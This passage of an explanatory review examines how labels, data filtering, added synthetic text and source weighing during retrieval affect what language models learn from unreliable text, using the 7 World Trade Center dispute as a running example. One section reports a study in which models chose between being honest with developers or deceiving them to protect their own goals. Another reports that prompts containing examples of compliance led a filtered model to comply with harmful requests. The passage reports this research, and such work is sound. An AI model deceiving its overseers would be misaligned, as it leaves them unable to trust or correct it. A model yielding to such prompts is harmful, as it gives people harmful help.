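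Most users will not supply a label, so the model also has to work without one. Developers therefore leave the labels off some of the text, either throughout training or in a final stage. In the example, the model learns the 0.40 from this unlabelled text.

### Good and bad tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels to make models write more acceptable text. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. In the main experiment, a classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, and the researchers put a "good" tag before the sentences that passed and a "bad" tag before the rest. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" tag. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way.

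The tags also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide. The tagged models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests, but not on a programming test. Dropping the worst-scoring documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it lowered general ability more than any other method tested. Introducing the tags late was less effective: the score for personal information was 0.0013 with tags from the start and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half of training.

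Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. This could help with true quotations in false articles, since the quotation and the story around it could get different tags. But although the researchers list falsehoods first among the kinds of text models should not imitate, none of their three tasks involved any. A classifier may be unable to tell a false sentence from a true one by its wording, as it often can with an insult.

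### Source tokens and the capacity for facts

Another argument for labels is that they help a model use its limited memory well. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store by training it on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times.

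The researchers then added junk, so that only an eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people, so large that most never appeared in training. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful facts could fall by a factor of 20. Training for longer reduced this drop to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures per fact and 1.3 at 1,000.

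Junk text in the training data cut the knowledge a model stored after 100 exposures to each biography by a factor of 20. Putting one special token in front of every useful biography reduced that to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. The model was given no information that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as Wikipedia's, and suggest that adding addresses to all training text would let models learn which sites are rich in knowledge.

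The junk in this experiment is very unlike misinformation, though. It described different people from the useful biographies, so it never contradicted them, and each junk biography appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing from it. A popular myth consists of a few claims repeated very often. The experiment closest to that case used junk about only 1,000 people, repeated very many times. The model presumably learned that junk thoroughly, yet its capacity for useful facts didn't fall, even without a special token. So the first experiment shows that a source token can stop noise from crowding out facts, but not what the token would do when two sources disagree about the same fact.

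### Web addresses on real text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this on ordinary web text. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's domain name in front of it but did not train the model to predict the name. For the last 10%, they used text without labels. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model of the same size trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling reduced the data needed by a third. Models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also improved, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

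The cooldown was essential. A model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% when tested without labels. The team had the resources for only one full run of each experiment, but when they repeated the last tenth of ordinary training with different data, the average varied by only about 0.1 points.

They also replaced every domain name with a random string, so all documents from Wikipedia still shared a label, but a meaningless one. The model again scored 56.7%, so the benefit didn't depend on recognizing the names of reputable sites. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%, while labelling documents only with a domain ending such as "org" gave 56.2%. The labels seem to help because they group similar documents together.

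Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain this. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, much as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested, or the labels may help it organize what it learns without it knowing which groups are better. The test with random strings is compatible with both. Only the first mechanism would help with unreliable text, and even then a "useful" source might just be one whose text is informative or easy to learn from.

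Labels also gave the researchers some control over the finished model, despite the cooldown. When they put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right. It got 53.6% right with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. Inventing a suitable address for each kind of test, such as one for a fact-quiz site, raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses made almost no difference to an ordinary model. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the labelled model's writing much less toxic.

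### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Labels appeared on 90% of the text throughout training, with no separate final phase on unlabelled text. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without labels on all 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format gave no such benefit.

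Web addresses helped only when the prompt contained five worked examples before the question. The labelled model then averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for the ordinary one. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the five-example average to 46.1%. The team also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' method with its cooldown, perhaps because it used different data, models and testing software.

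Some of the same researchers later found that the quality scores had been too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used the same data and a similar model, but kept an extra digit of the classifier's original score, so the labels ran from about 25 to 50 instead of having only three levels. With these finer scores, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. More specific topic labels also helped, but saved only 20 billion tokens.

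The team also tried putting the labels after the text, which makes the model predict the label from the document. Other researchers have used this order to train models to cite their training documents. The table gives the average score on nine tests at the end of training.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
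| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five empty tokens | 47.1 | – |

A model trained with both the web address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but finished about level with one that had no labels. The researchers don't have a firm explanation, and they say it is still unclear why labels help at all.

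The last row of the table complicates the case for labelling. The five tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information, but they still produced some of the benefit. The researchers examined the model's attention, which governs how much it draws on each earlier token, and found that its attention to the five tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality. The model had apparently learned to recognise quality by itself, which fits the view that models can do so without labels.

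"Quality" in both studies means educational value. A Llama model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for how educational they were, and FineWeb-Edu's developers trained the classifier on these ratings. They kept only pages that scored about 3 or more, so even the lowest-rated text in these experiments had passed a quality filter. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a label would work on a hoax, and a well-written hoax with diagrams and citations might score quite well.

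### When labels make a model worse at inference

Labels could also leave a model with less practice at judging text for itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using sentences from artificial grammars. Five binary choices determined each sentence's grammar, so there were 32 grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. For the labelled models, half the training sentences had a label and the other half had blanks in its place.

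The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically. Given the first five symbols, the model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time. The model trained with labels for three of the five choices succeeded 7% of the time, and the one trained with labels for all five never succeeded. Given 25 symbols, every model trained with labels did at least slightly better than the one trained without them.

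Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts, as in the earlier formula for a mixture of authors. Training with labels makes it easier for the model to learn how to continue a known kind of text, but makes it worse at recognizing the kind from the prompt. This weakness does no harm when the prompt is long enough to make the kind obvious. Probes of the models' activations supported this account. After five symbols, the probes found almost no information about which grammar was in use in the models trained with three or five labels, but by 50 to 100 symbols these models had largely caught up.

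The usual measures missed the problem. Without labels at test time, all the models had about the same average loss, and they were equally well calibrated. (Calibration here concerns the next symbol in a made-up language, so it isn't evidence about confidence in factual claims.)

This weakness could matter in practice, because a question such as "Did explosives bring down 7 World Trade Center?" is short and carries no label. The experiments on real text give some evidence that the harm is limited. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses did no worse than the ordinary model when the prompt contained no worked examples. In *Beyond URLs*, probes identified a document's quality and author more accurately from the activations of models trained with web addresses than from those of the ordinary model. However, those probes used up to 100 tokens of each document, a length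 at which Higuchi and colleagues would expect little or no harm.

### Labels in newer models

Developers have begun to use labels in training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. To help the model learn more from the same data, its developers put a readable line before each training document, giving the document's type, language, subject and source. At first they included this line in the loss, so the model also learned to predict it. Later they excluded it, because they thought the model had already learned to use the labels and that training should focus on the text.

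*MAPLE* (2026) studies questions whose answers depend on location. Including source and place labels in pretraining on news text gave a modest but consistent benefit over supplying them only when the model answers. The paper proposes doing the same with dates, so that a model could distinguish the right answers to "Who is the president?" in different years. Labels suit such questions because each competing answer is valid somewhere or at some time. They are less useful when sources disagree about a fact, as NIST and AE911Truth do about why a building fell, because a label identifies the source of an answer without showing whether the answer is right.

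Other researchers use labels as warnings about harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), developers insert a special token throughout passages that a classifier has judged unsafe. When the finished model writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations that make this token likely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that a package of measures including these warnings made models safest in ordinary use when it began partway through pretraining, but worked best with the search procedure when it began at the start. Both papers are about harm, which is different from unreliability, since a passage can be dangerous because it is true.

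An ordinary label is also easy to forge because it is just text, and anyone who writes a prompt could include NIST's address. Castillo and colleagues built a model, Mancelle-3B, that keeps its labels in a separate channel, which the text cannot alter. For each passage of about 256 tokens, the labels list some of 844 possible features as present and some as absent. When the model writes, it predicts the features of its next passage unless someone sets them. Steering through this channel had a stronger effect than steering comparable open models by prompt or by changing their activations, and it held up better against prompts designed to undo it. The tests measured how well the researchers could control the model's writing, but not what the model believed.

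### Whether labels reduce belief in false claims

Neither faster learning nor better steering shows that a model disbelieves text from a source labelled as poor. The training objective rewards the model for predicting what an unreliable site will write next, so the model must learn that site's claims to do well. Successful steering shows that the model has learned to associate those claims with the label, but not that it keeps them out of its answers when there is no label.

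A label can steer a model very effectively and still make its answers less true. In an example from *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the researchers gave a model the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and asked it to finish a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. They also amplified the label's influence by exaggerating the difference it made to the model's predictions. The model attributed the assassination to Caesar's taste in makeup when they doubled that difference, and to his wearing too much jewellery when they quadrupled it.

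None of the main experiments on labels in pretraining directly measured belief in false claims. Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity, personal information and coding style. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many useful facts a model stored, and the studies of FineWeb-Edu tested general knowledge, language and reasoning. Gao and colleagues came closest to measuring false belief, because one of their ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

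| Model size | Training text | Ordinary training | Training with web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Labels improved the TruthfulQA score at 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections of web text, but not at any other size. It's also doubtful that a higher score means fewer false beliefs. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% after a tenth of its training and 35.2% at the end, while its average on all ten tests rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The model trained only on labelled text had the lowest average but the highest TruthfulQA score of the group, 41.0%. A model may do well on TruthfulQA partly because it hasn't yet learned the myths.

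Finetuning experiments provide more direct evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags that made a model rely less on an unreliable source, but the effect was small, and the model had first seen that source contradicted many times. A web address could work the same way only if the rest of the training text often shows the site to be wrong. Even an explicit label may not be enough. Slocum and colleagues found that documents marked as false still increased belief in their claims, though less than unmarked documents did.

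Another difficulty is that a source label also applies to any true statements the source quotes. If the AE911Truth article is labelled with its site's address, so is the NIST measurement it quotes. The model still learns the measurement, and because NIST has also reported it, a user who adds a reliable site's label to the prompt to get reliable text may still see it. But a true statement that appears only on unreliable sites could be missing from those answers, even if the model has learned it.

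Tagging individual sentences would avoid this, but somebody would first have to know which sentences are true. A more modest option is to label each quotation with its speaker as well as its publisher. Developers wouldn't have to judge whether the claim is true, but they would need a reliable way to identify the speaker and check that the quotation is accurate.

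## The view that unreliable text should be removed

The third view is that developers should remove text they judge unreliable before pretraining begins. A developer who can't tell which sentences of a false article are true may prefer to drop the whole article. Most leading labs already filter their training text to some degree.

The argument for removing unreliable text is that a model can't learn a claim from text it never sees, whereas a label works only if it affects what the model learns. Removal may also lose few true claims, since a model that never sees the AE911Truth article can still learn about the free fall from NIST.

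The weakness of removing unreliable text is that a model can still learn from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from the scraps of French quoted in them. A small number of planted documents can also change a model. A filter for false claims therefore has to be thorough, and it has to recognize which claims are false.

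### What filters measure

The crudest filters are rules that discard a page if it is very short, repeats itself or contains words from a list. Another rule, a blocklist of sites, comes closest to judging reliability, because somebody has looked at each site and excluded it. But it removes everything on a listed site, including accurate quotations, and misses copies of the same article posted elsewhere.

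Other filters give each document a score. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes three ways of doing this:

- A classifier estimates how much the document resembles a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, books or journal articles.
- A small language model trained on the reference collection measures how predictable the document is.
- A large language model reads the document and rates it for various kinds of quality.

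The first two methods measure how closely a text resembles respectable writing, so they may rate a polished hoax above an accurate but badly written eyewitness account. Model-written ratings can be more specific. For example, *QuRating* (2024) has a separate score for "facts and trivia". But that score measures how much factual material a text contains, so a page of precise but wrong figures can still score highly.

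Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested the quality filter used for GPT-3 on articles from US high school newspapers. The filter tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, and its scores didn't match how factual a text was. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, quality filters in general give scores that don't correspond to whether a text is truthful or has won a Pulitzer Prize.

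### Removing a whole topic

Filters are much better at recognizing what a text is about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered by topic to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their stronger filter deleted every flagged document, over 8% of the pretraining text. Their weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

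On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the training computation.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on the removed subject. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge here, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. A more informative test hides the options and checks which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability. On this test, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strongly filtered one 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability fell only from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strong filter, and rose to 57.9% with the weaker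 one.

The effects of filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on papers about the removed subject, more than ten times as many as the effects of the best post-training methods did. Ordinary finetuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the removed knowledge, though it quickly reversed the effects of one of the post-training methods. If developers could remove a false belief by filtering, the belief would probably be hard to reintroduce by accident.

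However, removing a text from training doesn't stop a model from using it when a search tool or a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models then did well, as did the unfiltered one.

Removing a topic is also much easier than removing the falsehoods about it. A filter can identify a biology paper by words such as "phlebovirus", but AE911Truth and NIST use the same words for columns, floors and free fall. A topic filter would have to remove both groups' texts, which would leave the model with no view about the building.

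### Counting what is lost

Removing unreliable text also removes the true claims in it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 poor articles, each with 5 true claims and 7 false ones. A filter that removes 900 of the articles deletes 6,300 false claims and 4,500 true ones, and leaves 700 false ones.

The harm from removing 4,500 true claims depends on how many of them appear elsewhere. If reliable pages repeat 80% of them, the model loses the other 900. These are likely to be claims that only unreliable publishers reported, such as an awkward admission that the mainstream press ignored.

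A filter could instead judge each claim separately. The table compares the article filter with two claim filters, one that correctly classifies 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and one that correctly classifies 70% of each.

| Filter | False claims deleted | True claims deleted | False claims left | True claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Removes 900 articles | 6,300 | 4,500 | 700 | 500 |
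| Judges claims, 90% right | 6,300 | 500 | 700 | 4,500 |
| Judges claims, 70% right | 4,900 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 3,500 |

The better claim filter removes as many false claims as the article filter and keeps 4,000 true ones that the article filter discards. The worse one also keeps more true claims but leaves three times as many false ones in the text. Each claim filter makes 12,000 judgements, compared with 1,000 for the article filter. The claim judgements are also harder, because an article's site and tone are clues to its reliability, but a false sentence may look just like the true one before it.

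A claim filter can also delete true sentences that report mistaken opinions. "Chandler believes the measurement points to demolition" is true even though Chandler is mistaken. If the filter scores the opinion instead of the whole sentence, it will delete the sentence, and the model won't learn what Chandler thinks.

### Filtering smaller pieces of text

Rathi and Radford provide the best evidence that finer filtering is worth the extra effort, though they too were removing a topic. They wanted models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They trained a classifier to judge every token, then compared the effects of filtering tokens and filtering whole documents on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

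For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

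The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. One replaced each token with a placeholder. The other, called loss masking, left the text intact but excluded the medical tokens from the training loss, so the model received them as input but was not trained to predict them.

With loss masking, a developer could give a model the whole AE911Truth article but train it to predict only the sentence that reports NIST's measurement. The model would then have the context of who was quoting NIST and why, without being trained to reproduce the article's false argument for demolition. Rathi and Radford didn't test anything like this, and they caution that a model may still learn something about masked text from reading it. The larger obstacle is building a classifier to identify false sentences, because they lack the kind of distinctive vocabulary that medical text has.

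### Using the model's own judgement

One possible source of truth labels is the model itself. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025), the researchers split finetuning documents into single claims, deleted some, and had a language model join the rest back together. They compared two ways of choosing which claims to keep. One checked each claim against a reference article from Wikipedia, and the other used a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the claim was true.

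They also compared Wikipedia articles with articles that the model had written itself. To make the comparison fair, they kept the same number of claims per article under each method. The table shows results for one model, Mistral 7B, when it wrote biographies of people who were not in its finetuning data.

| Finetuning text | Claims kept | Correct claims in new biographies | Refusals to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
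| No finetuning | – | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | All treated as true | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia | Those the model judged true | 66.9% | 32.2% |
| Model's own articles | Random selection | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| Model's own articles | Those Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 27.6% |
| Model's own articles | Those the model judged true | 76.6% | 29.3% |

Filtering by the model's own judgement worked better than filtering by outside evidence, although the latter left more accurate training text. The model also became more accurate when the researchers deleted Wikipedia claims that it didn't judge to be true, even though most of those claims were presumably true.

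Newman and colleagues think familiarity explains this. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know may teach it to make claims about unfamiliar things, some of which it then invents. Claims that passed only the model's own judgement tended to be less detailed than those that only Wikipedia supported. The pattern held across three models and three subjects (the others were plot summaries and medical terms), but the difference was sometimes very small. For plot summaries written by Llama 2, the two filters scored 59.2% and 59.1%.

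Much of the gain also came from making fewer claims. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and even a random filter raised accuracy by 24 points. The method also depends on outside evidence, because the researchers trained the probes on labels from the Wikipedia check. One probe failed completely, rejecting every claim in the Wikipedia biographies.

A worse limitation for unreliable text is that the method keeps a model close to what it already believes, which reduces invention but can't teach it anything new. If pretraining had left a model believing in the demolition theory, the model might well keep the theory and delete NIST's explanation. It could also delete an accurate quotation simply because it was unfamiliar.

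### What bad text teaches

A model can also lose things other than facts when bad text is removed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. As expected, more 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. On ToxiGen, a test designed to elicit offensive remarks about minorities, the average toxicity score was 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text and 49.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text.

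After treatment the order reversed, and the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model. Steering shifted the models' activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. With weak steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 16.3. The clean model scored 19.8 even with strong steering, which did much more damage to its general ability to predict text. Preference training, a common post-training method, lowered the scores to 27.5 with 4chan data and 38.9 without. Supervised finetuning showed the same pattern, but the difference was under two points.

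Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents a rare concept poorly, mixed up with unrelated ones, so the concept is hard to suppress without disturbing the others. Consistent with this, probes detected toxicity more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text. With steering, the benefit of adding such text peaked at around 10%, but they don't expect that figure to hold for every model.

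Reading some hoaxes may help a model recognize one, just as reading insults may help it recognize an insult. The analogy is imperfect because a model can often recognize an insult by its wording alone, while spotting a false claim about a building may require knowing about the building.

A filter that removed every untrue sentence would also remove novels. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. One learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the first guessed 65% of hidden words correctly and the second 63%. On unseen novels, the first guessed 54% correctly and the second 66%.

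The novels made the second model two points worse on factual prose, perhaps less, since it also saw a quarter less Wikipedia. They also made it better at predicting certain words, even within Wikipedia, including "you", "she", "say", "asks", "know", "want" and "would". These words show who is speaking and what they think or want. A model needs them to follow a passage in which one person reports another's opinion, so removing fiction might make it worse at telling a quoted speaker apart from the writer. However, the experiment measured only word prediction, and today's models are trained on so much other dialogue that they may not need novels to learn this distinction.

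### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Developers can also dilute bad text with good text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared removal with dilution for text about AI. They suspected that a model trained on many stories of treacherous AIs would be more likely to behave treacherously. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested each on scenarios with two options, such as being honest with its developers or deceiving them to protect its own goals.

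The researchers trained one model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of pretraining documents. They trained another on all the documents, with about 1% synthetic text added in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well. A third had the same amount of synthetic text, but about AI systems acting badly. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match one set of questions and held out a second set that had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

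| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. After post-training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding good examples lowered the average score across seven ability tests by up to 4 points, while filtering lowered it by about 1.

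Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no such situations. The comparison somewhat favours adding documents over filtering, because the added documents were written for this kind of test, with thousands for each question in the first set. Still, the large effect on the second set suggests that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, and choosing between two options is very different from acting in the world.

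Adding good text may not work as well for facts. If a model matches the frequencies in its training text, and 40 of the 100 documents that answer a question repeat a myth, deleting 20 of those 40 lowers the myth's probability from 0.40 to 20/80, or 0.25. A developer would have to add 60 documents with the right answer to get the same result, since 40/160 is also 0.25. Removal would therefore do more per document if models only matched frequencies. The advantage of addition in Tice and colleagues' experiment must come from something else, probably what the model learned from the examples about how to choose.

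Adding text can also fail. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. They found no convincing benefit, and training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on biology. They suspect that the errors were too scattered to form a coherent false belief, while the biological vocabulary helped the models guess. Unrelated errors may therefore do less harm than a single consistent story like AE911Truth's.

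### Toxicity, behaviour and facts

Filtering worked well for dangerous biology but much less well for toxicity and AI behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because dangerous biology is precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small share of its training documents. Toxicity is a tendency that a model can show without having learned any particular fact.

A test of the idea compared two existing models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which had been trained on text filtered for harmful content. Filtering had made the model behave better by default but had left it easier to manipulate through the prompt. Without any attack, the filtered model scored 0 for complying with harmful requests and the other scored 0.16. When the prompt included examples of an assistant complying, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the other scored 0.67.

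False beliefs can involve both specific knowledge and general tendencies. The claim that explosives brought down 7 World Trade Center is specific, and a model that never read it would be unlikely to produce it unprompted. For claims like this, the biology results are the better guide, provided that a filter can find nearly every copy. But a readiness to believe well-made hoaxes is more like a tendency, and the toxicity results suggest that removing every hoax could leave a model less able to resist one. None of these pretraining experiments removed false claims and then measured what the model believed, so how far either set of results applies is still a guess. The risk from filtering is greatest when a user pastes in the AE911Truth article, because a model trained without any such text would be reading the argument for the first time.

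## The view that sources should be weighed when the model answers

Users and search tools will keep putting articles like AE911Truth's into prompts, whatever developers do to the training text. On the fourth view, the best time to judge such an article is when the model answers, because it then has the question and can compare the article with other sources.

On this view, a source has no single level of reliability. AE911Truth's article is good evidence of what David Chandler thinks but poor evidence of why World Trade Center 7 fell, so a single reliability rating for the site would be wrong for one of those questions. Reliability also changes over time. NIST denied any free fall in its draft report but acknowledged some in its final report. A model that has only learned to trust NIST could repeat either version, unless it reads both documents when it answers and checks which came later.

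Judging sources when the model answers also makes mistakes easier to fix. If a news site gets worse, a developer can change its rating without retraining the model, and users can look at the pages behind an answer. No one needs to delete the false article, because a model that also has NIST's report could confirm the quotation about free fall and still reject the argument for explosives.

### Retrieval and knowledge conflicts

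In *retrieval*, a search program searches a private collection or the open web for the documents that best match a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then use facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training. But a document can match the question closely and still be false or out of date, and a search usually returns several documents, which often disagree.

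Researchers call such a disagreement a *knowledge conflict*. Sometimes two retrieved texts contradict each other. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, looked up a claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. They found reports on opposite sides from the BBC and Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site considers untrustworthy. A retrieved text can also contradict what the model learned in training, as NIST's final report would if the model had learned only the draft. Some researchers include conflicts within the model's own knowledge, which might show up as different answers when the same question is reworded.

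Ge and colleagues turned 3,180 fact-checked claims into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 judged that 611 of the claims, about a fifth, had results both supporting and contradicting them, and human annotators confirmed 287 of these. Such conflicts are probably less common for ordinary questions, since fact-checkers choose disputed claims. The annotators weren't especially good judges of sources. They considered about 70% of the misleading sources that a rating site flags as unreliable to be trustworthy.

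### Which sources models prefer

Early work looked more at a page's content than at its publisher. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages with conflicting answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Relevance to the question mattered far more than style. The models chose a page's answer substantially more often when the researchers added a line at the top saying that the page was about the question. Scientific references and a confident tone tended to make no difference or to make the models less likely to choose it.

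Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, then isolated the effect of the source. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on facts about fictional people, buildings, products and other things, so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. They paired each fact with an equally plausible alternative, such as a different date of birth, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. The sources were fictional too: government agencies, local newspapers, people with common names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

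Each prompt presented the two versions as tables and asked the model to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer with and without named sources, and presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position. They defined the preference for the source of version A as

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

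For example, if naming an agency as the source for A and a social media account as the source for B raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a version with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

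This order doesn't show that the models reason carefully about sources, though it seems sensible. Nothing in the prompts showed which version was right, yet most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option. The models' stated opinions of sources also didn't reliably match their choices. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, the models' answers significantly contradicted their earlier behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

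### Repetition

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues presented conflicting claims from a government agency and social media accounts, and varied how the accounts' version appeared. The table's last column gives the average change in preference compared with showing one account's version in a single table.

| Social media version | Version the models preferred | Change (points) |
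|---|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two accounts | Government | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | Social media | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, from the same account | Social media | 30.0 |

The models responded almost entirely to the repeated text. A second account made little difference unless the table also appeared twice, and a second copy of the table from the same account was nearly as persuasive as one from a different account.

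A careful reader would do roughly the opposite, giving more weight to reliable sources and no extra weight to repetition. Suppose an agency is right 90% of the time and a social media user 60% of the time (illustrative figures), and they give conflicting accounts that are otherwise equally likely. The agency multiplies the odds of its account by 9, and each independent user multiplies the odds of the other account by 1.5. Against two users, the odds still favor the agency's account by 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, and outweighing it would take six independent users. A second identical post from the same user adds nothing. If a search returned one copy of NIST's report and a dozen reposts of the AE911Truth article, the reposts should count as one source.

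Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original order of trust. They had more success with finetuning, which they tried on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to match the teacher's answers to prompts without repetition, even when the student's own prompt contained a repeated table:

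$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(f_t(U) \,\|\, f_s(R)\big)$$

Here $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's and student's answer probabilities, $U$ is the prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

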